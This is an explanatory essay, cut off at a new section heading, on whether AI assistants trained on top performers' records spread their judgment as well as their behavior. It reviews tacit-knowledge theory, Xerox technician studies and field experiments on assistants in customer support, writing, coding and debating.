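# Do AI assistants that spread top performers' behavior also spread their judgment?

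## What would it mean for an assistant to pass on judgment?

An AI assistant is a system that suggests what a worker should say, write or do, while the worker makes the final decision. Many assistants learn from records of skilled work. They appeal to employers partly because they can help a novice produce work close to that of a top performer. Economists have measured this effect among customer-support agents and in other jobs. Here, a novice is someone with little experience of the task, and a top performer is someone who ranked high on the job's own performance measure before the assistant was introduced.

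Top performers do well partly because they know what to do when the usual answer fails. An assistant that passes on only the usual answers can improve other workers' results without giving them that ability. The company may then have staff who look similarly skilled but cannot tell when the assistant is wrong, which is a problem if the company also relies on them to check it.

### From a chat log to a suggestion

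In customer support, for example, a company builds such an assistant from stored chats between agents and customers. For each chat, the company records whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took, and what rating the customer left. Engineers then use these outcomes to select the examples worth copying, taking either chats from the agents with the best averages or the individual chats that ended best.

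Training turns each selected chat into a series of prediction exercises. For each message the agent typed, the model receives the conversation up to that point and assigns probabilities to possible next messages. Training then adjusts the model to make the agent's actual message more probable. In symbols, if s is the situation and a is what the expert did, training raises the sum of log p(a | s) over all the recorded pairs. Training a model to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation is called imitation learning. Most current assistants start from a language model already trained on a great deal of other text, so they can draw on more than the company's logs.

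When a new customer writes in, the model generates a reply and the software displays it beside the chat. The agent can send, edit or ignore it.

Some of the expert's work never reaches the novice. The log records what the agent typed, but not a reply the agent considered and rejected, or the look at an account page that ruled it out. The outcome applies to the whole chat, so a careless sentence in a successful chat gets the same credit as the sentence that solved the problem. The novice also usually sees a suggested reply without the reason for it.

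### One sentence, two agents

Suppose a company sells a note-taking app, and a customer complains that notes made on a laptop do not appear on the phone. Two agents, handling this complaint in separate chats, send the same reply, "Please delete the app from your phone and install it again." This usually works, because the notes are stored on the company's servers and the new copy of the app downloads them. But a customer who has just spent a week offline may have notes that exist only on the phone, and deleting the app would erase them. The senior agent knew this and sent the reply after checking that the phone had contacted the server that morning. The junior agent sent it because it is the standard reply.

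Behavior is what a worker visibly says or does, so a record of the work can capture it. Judgment is choosing well when past examples do not settle the case, and it includes noticing that a suggestion is wrong. The two agents behave identically here, but only the senior agent has judgment.

Judgment can leave traces in the logs. At some point the senior agent probably had a case like the traveller's and wrote something different ("Before you delete anything, connect to wifi and wait"). That message is behavior too. With enough such chats, a model could learn when to send it instead of the usual one, provided the travellers mentioned their trips in the chat. But then past examples would cover the traveller's case, and testing judgment would require an odd case that nobody has logged. How far a model can get beyond its examples is a separate, large question.

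### What experts cannot write down

Asking the senior agent for a list of exceptions is an obvious remedy, but the list will probably be incomplete. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic reason in *The Tacit Dimension*, where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". This is usually called tacit knowledge, and Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that skills are the plainest case. Someone can know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. Polanyi traced this to the direction of attention. People can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or ignorant of the details they rely on while attending to something else. If they turn their full attention to one of those details, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole.

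Tacit knowledge and judgment overlap but differ. Keeping one's balance takes tacit knowledge but no hard choice, and a judge may decide a novel case and then write out twenty pages of reasons. Polanyi's point still suggests that a written account of skilled work will tend to leave out part of what the work involves, and that the people who wrote it may not notice.

Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, studied the company's repair technicians for years and saw continuous, highly skilled improvisation in the field. Xerox's official position, as Orr and Crowfoot (1992) reported in *Design by Anecdote*, was that technicians needed to know only how to read and use hand tools, because the service documentation directed everything else. The technician was supposed to look up the copier's error code in the manual and follow the instructions for that code.

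*Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) retells one of Orr's service calls, in a passage that *Transforming Capabilities* (Doty, 2003) reprints. A technician faced a machine that produced plenty of error codes and crashed whenever he tested it, but the codes did not match the crashes. The documentation tied faults to codes, so it didn't cover this case, and neither did his own experience. He called in a specialist, who was just as baffled. They could have replaced the machine, but both saw that this would be expensive and embarrassing for the corporation, and that they would lose the customer's faith and their own standing. So they kept at it for most of a day, trading stories of faults they had seen before, until they had an explanation that fit everything the machine had done. *Balancing Act* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) adds that the technicians had already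 tried the prescribed repair for each message, without success, and that the eventual solution became part of the local group's lore.

Sometimes the information a technician needed came from outside the machine. *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* (Orr, 2000) describes a copier that suddenly began to make very faint copies. The technician found no cause and changed the toner because there was nothing left to try. That fixed the fault, but nobody was satisfied because they couldn't explain why. Then a user mentioned having refilled the toner bottle. The refill was toner for a different model, which used opposite electrostatic charges. Technicians told each other this story as a reminder to look beyond the machine.

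Little of this would have appeared in a record of the work. The technicians filled out report forms with numbers for the affected areas of the machine, a crude description of the problem and a list of parts used. A model trained on those forms could have learned which parts technicians replace, but not to ask who filled the toner bottle.

In 1993 Xerox tried to put expertise into software by giving some technicians laptops with an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults using knowledge its builders have entered by hand. According to Orr, the program solved the problems it was programmed for, but these were not the majority of problems in the field, and he knew of only one real fault that it ever solved. Technicians already handled the routine faults almost without thinking. Whalen and Bobrow, who had set out to build a similar expert system, also found that technicians needed help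 with problems that no standard solution seemed to fit (*Communal knowledge sharing*, 2011).

The project changed course and became Eureka, a database of tips that technicians wrote and that other technicians and engineers vetted. Brown and Duguid describe an engineer in Brazil who was about to replace a color machine at a cost of about $40,000, found a tip from a technician in Montreal, and changed a 50-cent fuse instead. They put Eureka's total savings at an estimated $100 million. Orr, who watched technicians use Eureka in Canada, reported that nearly all of them had found it useful, but only about 20% had ever written a tip. Most thought their own practice was unremarkable and had trouble identifying any part of it worth reporting.

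In the fuse story, the technician in Montreal used judgment to find the fault, and the engineer in Brazil received the result as a short instruction. The instruction was correct, but it didn't teach the engineer how to find the next fault. An assistant could likewise do a lot of good by spreading the results of other people's judgment without passing on the judgment itself.

### Prediction and judgment

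The Xerox evidence comes from close observation of one company's technicians, and it counts against manuals and hand-built programs. There is good reason to expect more of today's assistants, because they learn from examples. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) points to face recognition, which people do easily and would struggle to codify, yet machine learning manages it by connecting images with names. So a model may still learn knowledge that nobody can put into words, as long as the examples show it being used.

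The same three economists distinguish prediction from judgment, and they give "judgment" a special meaning. In their model, a decision maker picks an action x, and the payoff u(x, θ) depends on the action and on an uncertain state of the world θ. A prediction is a signal s that reduces uncertainty about θ, and the decision maker then picks the x with the highest expected payoff given s. Judgment is the work of figuring out the payoff function u. Agrawal and colleagues assume this takes a person time and effort, whereas textbook decision theory treats u as known.

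Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that approving a genuine purchase earns the bank $5, approving a fraud loses $500, refusing a genuine customer costs $20 in goodwill, and refusing a fraud costs nothing. The bank should then approve whenever the chance of fraud is below about 4.8%. If refusing a genuine customer costs $100 instead, the threshold rises to about 17%. Given the same predicted 10% chance of fraud, the bank should refuse the transaction in the first case and approve it in the second.

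The economists' sense of judgment is narrower than choosing well when past examples do not settle the case. In their scheme, suspecting that the traveller's unsaved notes exist only on the phone counts as prediction, because it is a guess about the state of the world. Only weighing the loss of a week of notes against ten more minutes of chat counts as judgment. The copier technicians used both skills when they worked out what was wrong with the machine and decided that replacing it would cost too much. A novice who lacks either skill will send the wrong sentence, so the broader sense suits the study of assistants better.

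Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only humans can work out the payoffs. This is a premise of their model, not a finding, and it predates today's language models. Whether a language model can weigh payoffs in a new case is an empirical question.

### Where judgment could end up

If copying top performers' behavior also passes on their judgment, that judgment could end up in the model, in the worker while using the model, or in the worker even without the model.

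Researchers test the model's own judgment without involving workers. They collect unusual cases in which the standard reply would be a mistake, and have experts grade the model's suggestions. It is difficult to make sure the cases are new to the model. If a case was in the training data, a correct answer may only be recall.

The test of a worker's judgment is whether they can reject the assistant's bad suggestions. Experimenters plant errors among the suggestions and count how often people follow them. Following a wrong suggestion is called over-reliance. Someone who rejected every suggestion would score well on that count alone, so a sound experiment also counts the good suggestions that people turned down.

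Testing the worker alone means measuring unassisted performance, which is the quality or speed of their work with the assistant switched off. Assisted performance is the same measure with the assistant available. People improve with practice anyway, so a novice who has spent three months working with an assistant should be compared with one who has spent three months working without one. A novice who has memorized the line about reinstalling the app will do better alone on ordinary chats, but that is copied behavior, so testing for judgment also requires chats where the line is wrong.

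The three tests can give different results for the same assistant. A model that spots the traveller protects the customer even if the agent learns nothing from it. Average assisted performance, the figure companies most often track, can hide these differences. Suppose 95 chats in 100 are ordinary, and an assistant raises a novice's success on those from 70% to 90% while lowering it on the unusual ones from 40% to 20%. The overall rate rises from 68.5% to 86.5%, even though the novice solves half as many unusual cases as before.

 

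### Fair comparisons and a common unit

All of these tests compare people who had an assistant with people who did not. The comparison can mislead if workers chose whether to use the assistant, because keen or able workers may adopt a new tool first, and they would have outperformed the others even without it. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the assistant at random. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so the assistant caused any later difference too large to be due to chance. In small groups, chance alone can produce sizable differences. The result is also an average, so it may combine a large gain for novices with no gain for top performers.

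Studies also score work on different scales, such as chats solved per hour or marks out of ten. To compare them, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If agents average 60 points with an SD of 10, an assistant that adds 5 points has an effect of 0.5 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average agent above about 69% of the group, and a gain of 0.2 SD would lift the same agent above about 58%.

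The size of a standard deviation (SD) depends on who is in the group. If agents had very similar skill, with an SD of 5, the same 5 points would count as a full SD. Equal effects in SD could therefore mean different gains in the work for a class of beginners and a mixed workforce.

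## How far do assistants narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers?

The best-known evidence comes from customer support, where the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents during the rollout of an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Novices and lower-skilled agents gained roughly 30 to 34%, while the most experienced agents gained little. The economist Guy Lichtinger adds in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

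Ni, Wang and colleagues explain in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) that the agents gave technical support to business customers and that the assistant ran on a GPT model. The gain was mostly in speed, since customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved changed little on average. The assistant was an early one, as the first working paper came out in April 2023.

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, classify the study as a natural experiment, meaning that the researchers used a rollout carried out by others instead of assigning the tool at random. The comparison is fair only if agents with and without the assistant would otherwise have improved at the same pace.

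The study's explanation is that the assistant spread the stronger agents' practices. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) state as fact that the assistant learned from successful agents' conversations and passed on what they did. Ni and colleagues write more cautiously of "evidence consistent with" such spreading. Their caution seems right. If an assistant passes on what good agents write, novices should gain most, because top performers only get back what they already do. But novices would also gain most from a model that wrote competent support replies without ever having seen the company's best chats. To tell these explanations apart, a company could give some agents an assistant trained on top performers' chats and others an assistant without that training.

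### Writing and code

In an online experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had about 450 college-educated professionals write press releases, short reports and delicate emails, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In their review *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) report that participants with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and got about 18% better grades. Initial inequality in performance fell by half. Cruces and colleagues put the quality gain at 0.45 standard deviations and the time saving at 0.83.

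In software, Cui and co-authors ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and less experienced developers gained more, according to Cruces and colleagues. Commits, which are saved batches of changes to the code, rose by only about 13.6% in the same trials, as Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues report in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025).

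Weaker management consultants also gained more than stronger ones. On tasks that suited the model, the quality of their work rose by about 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half.

### Three quarters of a gap

Most of these studies compare people who already do the same job. Because employers select for skill and education, these workers differ less than people in general do. Cruces and colleagues wanted a wider range, so between September and November 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 for an online experiment. The lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course. The higher-education group had gone further.

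Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store, with an attached report containing text, a figure and a table. The participant had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, and could earn up to about $18 in gift cards for doing well. A random half was given an assistant built on GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded. A language model graded the replies against a detailed rubric, with two thirds of the score for content and one third for writing. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, and their scores corresponded closely to the model's.

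Without the assistant, the higher-education group scored 0.548 SD above the lower-education group. The assistant raised the lower-education group by 1.242 SD and the higher-education group by 0.834 SD. The gap that remained was therefore

0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.140 SD,

or 0.139 SD from the unrounded figures. The share of the gap that closed was

(0.548 − 0.139) / 0.548 ≈ 0.75.

All of these figures use the spread of scores in the lower-education group without AI as the unit, so the unit stays the same when the assistant changes how spread out scores are.

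The estimate that three quarters of the gap closed is rough. The remaining gap of 0.139 SD has a p-value of 0.110, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD. Even if the original gap was exactly 0.548 SD, anywhere from about two fifths of it to all of it could have closed. The estimates also measure the effect of having access to the assistant rather than using it. Sixteen percent of the people who had access never used it for the task, and about 13% of those who were supposed to work without AI probably used some anyway.

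With the assistant, both groups' scores rose by more than the original gap between them. Lower-education participants with the assistant outscored higher-education participants without it by about 0.69 SD on this task. The gap narrowed in content as well as in writing, so better prose doesn't fully explain the change. The two groups also became almost equally likely to name the root cause of the problem.

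### Where stronger workers gained more

Benzell and Myers list ten recent experiments that compared how much different workers gained from AI. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in seven of them and widened it in three, which covered investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating.

Large-scale data on programmers also suggest a widening gap. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers in six countries. They then compared each American developer's output at different levels of AI use. Moving from no AI use to using it for 29% of functions, the estimated US average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase came entirely from senior developers, who made 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant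 gain, although newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers.

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That would be a form of judgment, but their data consist of commit counts and don't show whether anyone checked the code. The study also leaves code quality to future research. Developers chose when to use AI, and someone starting a busy project may both write more code and use AI more. The study is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than Cui's experiments, in which less experienced developers gained more.

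Experienced workers do not always gain from AI assistants. In an early 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, though they believed they were faster. Dubach notes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that METR's later estimates were not reliable enough to show how large the gains are now.

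The debating result comes from a randomized trial with 142 undergraduates at two Spanish institutions in March and April 2023. In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) had students argue one-on-one about policies such as rent control. After an opening round without AI, half received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT (again GPT-3.5) and could use it to prepare. Each debater then spoke for five minutes, and three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored the recording.

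ChatGPT made no significant difference on average. Students on merit scholarships scored 11.8% higher with it, while the others scored only 1.5% higher, which could easily be chance. The scholarship result rests on roughly nine students with ChatGPT and twelve without, about 15% of all the students. Students in the top half of the opening round also gained, while the bottom half did not, but the paper gives the top half's gain as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another.

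The judges' separate marks are more informative than the totals. ChatGPT helped the weaker students state their position clearly but had no detectable effect on the credibility of their evidence. It greatly improved credibility for scholarship holders. GPT-3.5 tended to invent references, so students had to know which of its claims to use. Roldán-Monés argues that stronger people gain more when they cannot simply copy the answer. These students could not, because they had to make their arguments in person.

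### When the same tool narrows or widens

Benzell and Myers built a small model in which both patterns can occur. A job consists of two tasks, and a worker has a skill level at each, L₁ and L₂. A tool can perform the first task at level A. The worker uses the tool if A is higher than L₁ and otherwise ignores it. In the simplest version, output is

Y = √(max(L₁, A) × L₂).

Suppose that support work consists of finding a fix and explaining it to the customer, and that an agent's output is the square root of the product of their skill levels at the two tasks. In this invented example, the stronger agent has skill 9 at both tasks and the weaker agent has skill 4 at both, so their outputs are 9 and 4, a gap of 5. A tool that finds fixes at level 9 raises the weaker agent's output to √(9 × 4) = 6 and doesn't change the stronger agent's, so the gap falls to 3. If the tool later reaches level 25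 and both agents use it, their outputs are 15 and 10, and the gap returns to 5. At level 36, the gap is 6. The agents now find fixes equally well but still differ in how well they explain them, and that difference affects output more as the tool improves.

The difference in output grows in this last stretch, but the stronger agent still produces 1.5 times as much as the weaker one at every level from 9 upward. Studies of the same workers could therefore reach different results depending on whether they report percentage gains or differences in output.

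The tool widens the gap instead if the stronger agent is worse at the task that the tool performs. For example, suppose the stronger agent has skill 4 at finding fixes and 16 at explaining them, for an output of 8, while the weaker agent has 9 and 4, for an output of 6. A tool that finds fixes at level 9 helps only the stronger agent, whose output rises to 12, so the gap grows from 2 to 6.

Benzell and Myers think narrowing has been common because the tools were better than the worst workers but not the best, and because people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others. In American survey data on 1,618 people, math and verbal scores on the SAT college admission test correlated at 0.61. Within a single firm the correlation can be negative, because if the firm hires people of similar overall ability, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at the other.

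The model shows how the results could fit together, but testing it would require separate skill scores for each task, which Benzell and Myers urge future experimenters to collect. It also makes the strong assumption that workers know how good the tool is and hand over a task only when the tool would do it better. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this is "not innocuous", since people in some experiments did worse with AI than without it. Knowing when to rely on the tool is a large part of judgment, and the model assumes that every worker has that skill.

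Dang and Nguyen base their explanation on the expertise people need to separate good AI output from bad, which they call the "judgement burden". Weaker people can safely use output that is reliable or already checked, so gaps narrow. When users must do the sorting themselves, stronger people gain more. The debaters fit this explanation well. Dang and Nguyen's own study, which covered 170 students in a British economics course over two years, found that AI study materials checked by a tutor helped mainly the weakest students. But no group received unchecked materials, so the extra materials may have helped whether or not anyone checked them.

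### Other ways to shrink a gap

A gap in scores can also shrink because the scale has a maximum. Suppose two people score 5 and 8 out of 10, and the assistant improves each person's work by 4 points. The weaker one scores 9. The stronger one would score 12, but the scale stops at 10. The gap falls from 3 points to 1, even though the assistant helped both equally.

Cruces and colleagues checked whether the gap narrowed because scores hit a ceiling. With the assistant, about 13% of the lower-education group and 21% of the higher-education group scored in the top band, from 9.75 to 10. Most people still had room to improve, so the ceiling cannot explain most of the narrowing. It may explain a little, since more of the higher-education group had reached it.

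A more serious possibility is that the model did the task for everyone. If all participants submitted the same AI-written reply, the gap would be zero regardless of what they knew. Something like this happened in Argentina. Among participants who used the assistant, about two thirds asked it to draft the reply, and 64% pasted in its whole text. Those who sought its help with most parts of the task did about equally well however long they spent on it. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, too, most people with ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no change. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and warn that it may explain much of the narrowing of the gap in simple writing tasks.

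Pasting is only part of the explanation. The higher-education group pasted whole texts less often, by about 10 percentage points, and more often mixed the assistant's words with their own. They also gave it more detailed instructions about how to think through the problem. Cruces and colleagues suspect that such differences help explain why a gap remained. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a related result from education. Access to AI did not widen the gap between people with high and low grades, but a new gap appeared between people who were more and less skilled at using AI.

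The gap can also narrow when stronger workers do worse. In a field experiment at Alibaba, Ni and colleagues found that the gap in customer ratings narrowed partly because the best agents' ratings fell.

### The same task for everyone

Lichtinger accepts that AI narrows gaps within a task but objects to what people conclude from this, because the experiments hold the task fixed, while in real firms junior and senior people mostly do different things. A first-year associate at a law firm drafts memos, while a partner manages clients and develops legal strategy. An experiment that gives both of them a memo to write may show that the associate nearly catches up, but it doesn't test whether the associate could do the partner's job. Experiments that give workers a tool also can't capture a firm's decision to stop hiring associates because the AI can write the memos.

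Lichtinger raises the objection about inequality in the economy, but it matters even more for judgment. Firms tend to give their senior people the cases that the usual answer does not cover. Experiments tend to exclude those cases because they require tasks that everybody can attempt and graders can score. The Argentine task came with all the information participants needed and required no knowledge of the business. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70% of the experiments in their review used simple, well-defined tasks. They count preparing for a debate as simple, so a simple task does not guarantee that the gap will narrow.

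Even on a fixed task, the score measures what a person handed in, not how they produced it. As with the two support agents who sent the same reply about reinstalling the app, a participant in Argentina who checked the assistant's diagnosis would have earned the same marks for it as one who pasted it unread. Their scores would differ only on a task where the diagnosis was wrong.

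## Do assisted workers solve more problems, or only come across better?

A customer whose refund never arrives will often contact the company again, even if the first reply was polite. Repeat contacts are therefore a rough measure of whether agents solved the problem, rather than whether the customer liked the conversation. The experiment by Ni and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, measured both.

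The trial took place on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, where human agents take over the refunds, exchanges and repairs that a chatbot has failed to settle. It covered 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks from January 23, 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random, and the other 3,045 worked without one. The data cover about 2.56 million chats from those four weeks and the four weeks before.

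All the agents already had a panel showing the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies. The assistant added a box with two lines of text at the start of the chat. One line gave a diagnosis, for example that the customer had asked to exchange a product and the seller had not yet approved it. The other proposed a solution, such as offering to hurry the seller along. The agent could send this text with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

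### Higher ratings, same number of returning customers

With access to the assistant, agents identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, which saved about three seconds. Whole chats, which averaged nearly eight minutes, became 1.1% shorter. Customers rated about 15% of chats on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.042 points from 3.46. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the gain was only about 0.02 SD.

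The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%. The trial was large enough that the margin of error on the estimated change was about 0.4 percentage points, so it would probably have detected even a modest improvement.

Alibaba's rules help explain why repeat contacts did not fall. The company's standard procedures determined what agents could offer, and they stayed the same throughout the trial. If an exchange needed the seller's approval, an agent who diagnosed the problem faster still had to wait for it. The assistant could reduce repeat contacts only where agents had been choosing the wrong permitted solution, or explaining the right one so badly that customers came back. The result is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which workers have more freedom to choose a remedy. The assistant ran on early 2024 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.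 A current model might diagnose problems better, but the same rules would limit what agents could do about them.

Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure too. Some customers give up without complaining again, and others come back only to ask about a refund that is already on its way.

### The effect of access and the effect of use

The 0.042-point gain is the average effect of having access to the assistant, including for agents who ignored it. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. A company deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know the average effect of access, because its own staff will ignore some suggestions too. The effect of using the suggestions has to be estimated separately.

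Comparing chats in which agents used a suggestion with chats in which they didn't would be misleading, because weaker agents used the assistant more. Ni and colleagues instead relied on the random assignment. On days with rated chats, access raised the share of chats in which agents used a suggestion by 22.8 percentage points. If access affects ratings only through use, then a 22.8-point increase in use produced the whole gain of 0.042, and going from no use to use in every chat would produce

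0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.184 points.

The same division leaves the effect on repeat contacts at zero.

The calculation fails if the assistant also helps agents who never send its text. For instance, an agent might read the diagnosis and reply in their own words, which would not count as use. Ni and colleagues checked agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant change in their results. But this check is weak for ratings. The estimated gain among these agents was 0.039 points, almost the same as the overall gain, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The true effect on them could be zero or as large as everyone else's, so the 0.184 figure could be too high.

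### What customers responded to

When Alibaba's agents used the assistant, their customers wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often answered with just "yes" or "thank you". Agents spent as much time typing as before, but they replied faster and sent more messages per customer message. Customers had less explaining to do, which is a benefit even when the outcome is the same.

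In an earlier experiment that looked more closely at wording, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a subscription service for ready-made meals whose chat agents got an AI assistant on randomly staggered dates in 2021. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that the study covered 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations, and that agents with the assistant replied 22% faster. Customers' final messages also became more positive, after adjusting for how each conversation began.

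To find out why customer sentiment improved, Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, had a language model label every agent message by whether it expressed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. Agents with the assistant sent more of all three, and empathetic messages increased most. Accounting for these message types reduced the assistant's estimated effect on sentiment in the baseline group of chats from 0.321 to 0.106, on a scale with a maximum of 2, so most of the improvement was associated with the types of messages agents sent. A one-standard-deviation increase in empathetic messages was associated with a 0.378 rise in sentiment, compared with 0.076 for messages offering a solution.

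These are only associations, because nobody randomly assigned agents to write warmer messages. The labels are also rough, because the model tended to count some ordinary greetings as empathy. Still, the associations suggest that a customer's mood at the end of a chat depends much more on tone than on whether the agent offered a remedy. Replying quickly could even hurt an agent, because customers who had just dealt with a failed chatbot suspected that a very fast reply came from another bot. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that slower replies improved these customers' mood.

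The assistant sometimes helped agents find a better answer. When one customer wanted to cancel because of dietary restrictions, the assistant suggested offering a low-fat plan. Messages offering solutions increased more in chats about cancellations than in other chats.

For repeat complaints, however, agents with the assistant gave customers much more information but no more solutions. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because the company had opened a new fulfillment center. The assistant could help the agent identify the cause, but the agent could only offer credit, which the customer called "not a solution". The Harvard Business School AI Institute says that sentiment barely improved in such chats. The estimates in the appendices show a less stark difference, with sentiment gains of about 0.26 for repeat complaints and 0.41 for cancellations, though the first estimate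 is imprecise.

### The weakest and the strongest agents

At Alibaba, the average gain in ratings was small, but the effects varied widely between agents. Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into five groups by their average customer rating in the month before the trial. The table shows how often each group used the assistant and the estimated effects of having access to it.

| Group by earlier rating | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Change in rating (points) | Change in customers returning within three days (percentage points) |
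|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 39.3% | +0.812 | 0.0 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.185 | −0.1 |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.076 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.024 | −0.3 |
| Strongest fifth | 18.3% | −0.283 | +0.9 |

Ratings rose sharply for the weakest agents, but their customers made repeat contacts just as often as before. The strongest agents' ratings fell and their repeat contacts increased, the only statistically significant change in repeat contacts for any group. The strongest agents still had higher ratings than the weakest during the trial, at 3.85 against 2.98.

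As in the earlier customer-support study, the weakest agents' gain is not clear evidence that top performers' skill spread. Alibaba trained the assistant on service chats, order details and customer information, and Ni and colleagues don't say that the company selected the best agents' chats.

Chance may also account for part of the pattern, through regression to the mean. Agents received an average of about 37 ratings each in the month before the trial. With an SD of 1.8 points per rating, luck alone would typically move an agent's average up or down by about 0.3 points. The lowest fifth will therefore include agents who had an unlucky month, whose ratings would tend to rise the next month even without an assistant, while the highest fifth will include lucky agents, whose ratings would tend to fall.

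Researchers can solve this problem by comparing weak agents who have the assistant with equally weak agents who don't. Ni and colleagues describe making this comparison, but the regression they report has no term for how each group's ratings would have changed without the assistant. They list before-and-after ratings for each group of agents with the assistant, but not for the matching agents without it. They say the results hold when they rank agents by measures such as speed, which would largely avoid the problem, but they give no figures. The weakest agents probably gained most, but the true changes for the weakest and strongest agents may be closer to zero than the reported +0.812 and −0.283.

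### Why the best agents might have done worse

The fall in ratings among the strongest agents is surprising because they used the assistant in fewer than one chat in five. If it harmed only those chats, the ratings of those chats would have had to drop by about 1.5 points to lower the group's average by 0.283. Either the harm spread to other chats, or part of the fall had nothing to do with the assistant.

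Ni and colleagues propose a way for it to spread. Agents on Taobao handle two or three chats at once, and they think the assistant led the best agents to switch between chats more. They measured how long agents spent sending messages in other chats before coming back to a given customer. If the assistant were used in every chat, this time would rise by an estimated 26.9% for the strongest group, and no other group showed an increase. The strongest agents also took 9% longer to reply, with the delay coming late in the chat, after the assistant's part was over. The share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later returns did not change significantly. The quick returns would fit with customers getting tired of waiting and starting again.

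Ni and colleagues present this account as consistent with the data rather than proved, and the increase in time spent elsewhere is significant only at the 10% level. The account also doesn't explain why only the best agents would start switching more.

The researchers tested four other explanations and found little support for them. As far as the records show, the strongest agents did not get harder work or worse suggestions. Refunds made up about 77% of chats in every group, and the assistant's diagnoses were about equally accurate across groups. The strongest agents also did not lose time deciding whether to use a suggestion. They took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 for the weakest. They handled no more chats than equally strong agents without the assistant.

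The remaining explanation, over-reliance, is unlikely because Alibaba's strongest agents used the assistant less than half as often as its weakest. The earlier customer-support study had suggested over-reliance as the reason for a similar decline among its own best agents.

### Could agents tell which suggestions were right?

To test for over-reliance, Ni and colleagues also examined whether agents used good suggestions more often than bad ones. This is the trial's most direct measure of judgment. At the end of each chat, the agent had to record the kind of problem, such as a refund, an exchange or a repair. The researchers used keywords to identify the kind of problem the assistant's suggestion addressed, and checked whether it matched the agent's record.

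The weakest agents used 40.4% of matching suggestions and 37.0% of mismatched ones, a gap of 3.4 percentage points. The strongest used 19.7% and 15.5%, a gap of 4.2 points. Because the gaps are similar, the researchers conclude that the data do not show that the best agents are better at spotting the assistant's errors.

The conclusion depends on whether one compares relative differences or percentage points. In relative terms, the weakest agents used mismatched suggestions only 8% less often than matching ones, while the strongest used them 21% less often. Agents who rarely use suggestions cannot show a large gap in percentage points, so the relative figures may be fairer to the strongest agents. By either measure, both groups were only slightly selective, and the weakest used more than a third of the mismatched suggestions.

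The measure is also crude. It relies on the agent's own final category being correct, so a suggestion would count as a match even if a wrong diagnosis had misled the agent for the whole chat. The categories are also broad, so a suggestion about refunds can match a chat about a refund and still give the wrong advice. The standard reply about reinstalling the note-taking app would count as a match for the traveller whose notes it would erase.

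Five months after the trial, Alibaba surveyed agents who had taken part and received 834 responses. Two thirds of respondents said they tended to follow the assistant when they were busy, which gives some reason for concern because that is when they have least time to check its suggestions. In the chat records, however, agents used suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open. The records also show that agents sent more and more suggestions unedited over the four weeks, while the share they edited stayed about the same. They may have learned that the suggestions were usually good enough, or they may have stopped reading them closely.

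## Can a model learn judgment from records of what experts did?

When agents send suggestions unedited, as Alibaba's agents increasingly did, the customer depends on whatever judgment the model has. An assistant built on past chats can get that judgment only from what experts typed or from the model's earlier training.

### What copying recovers

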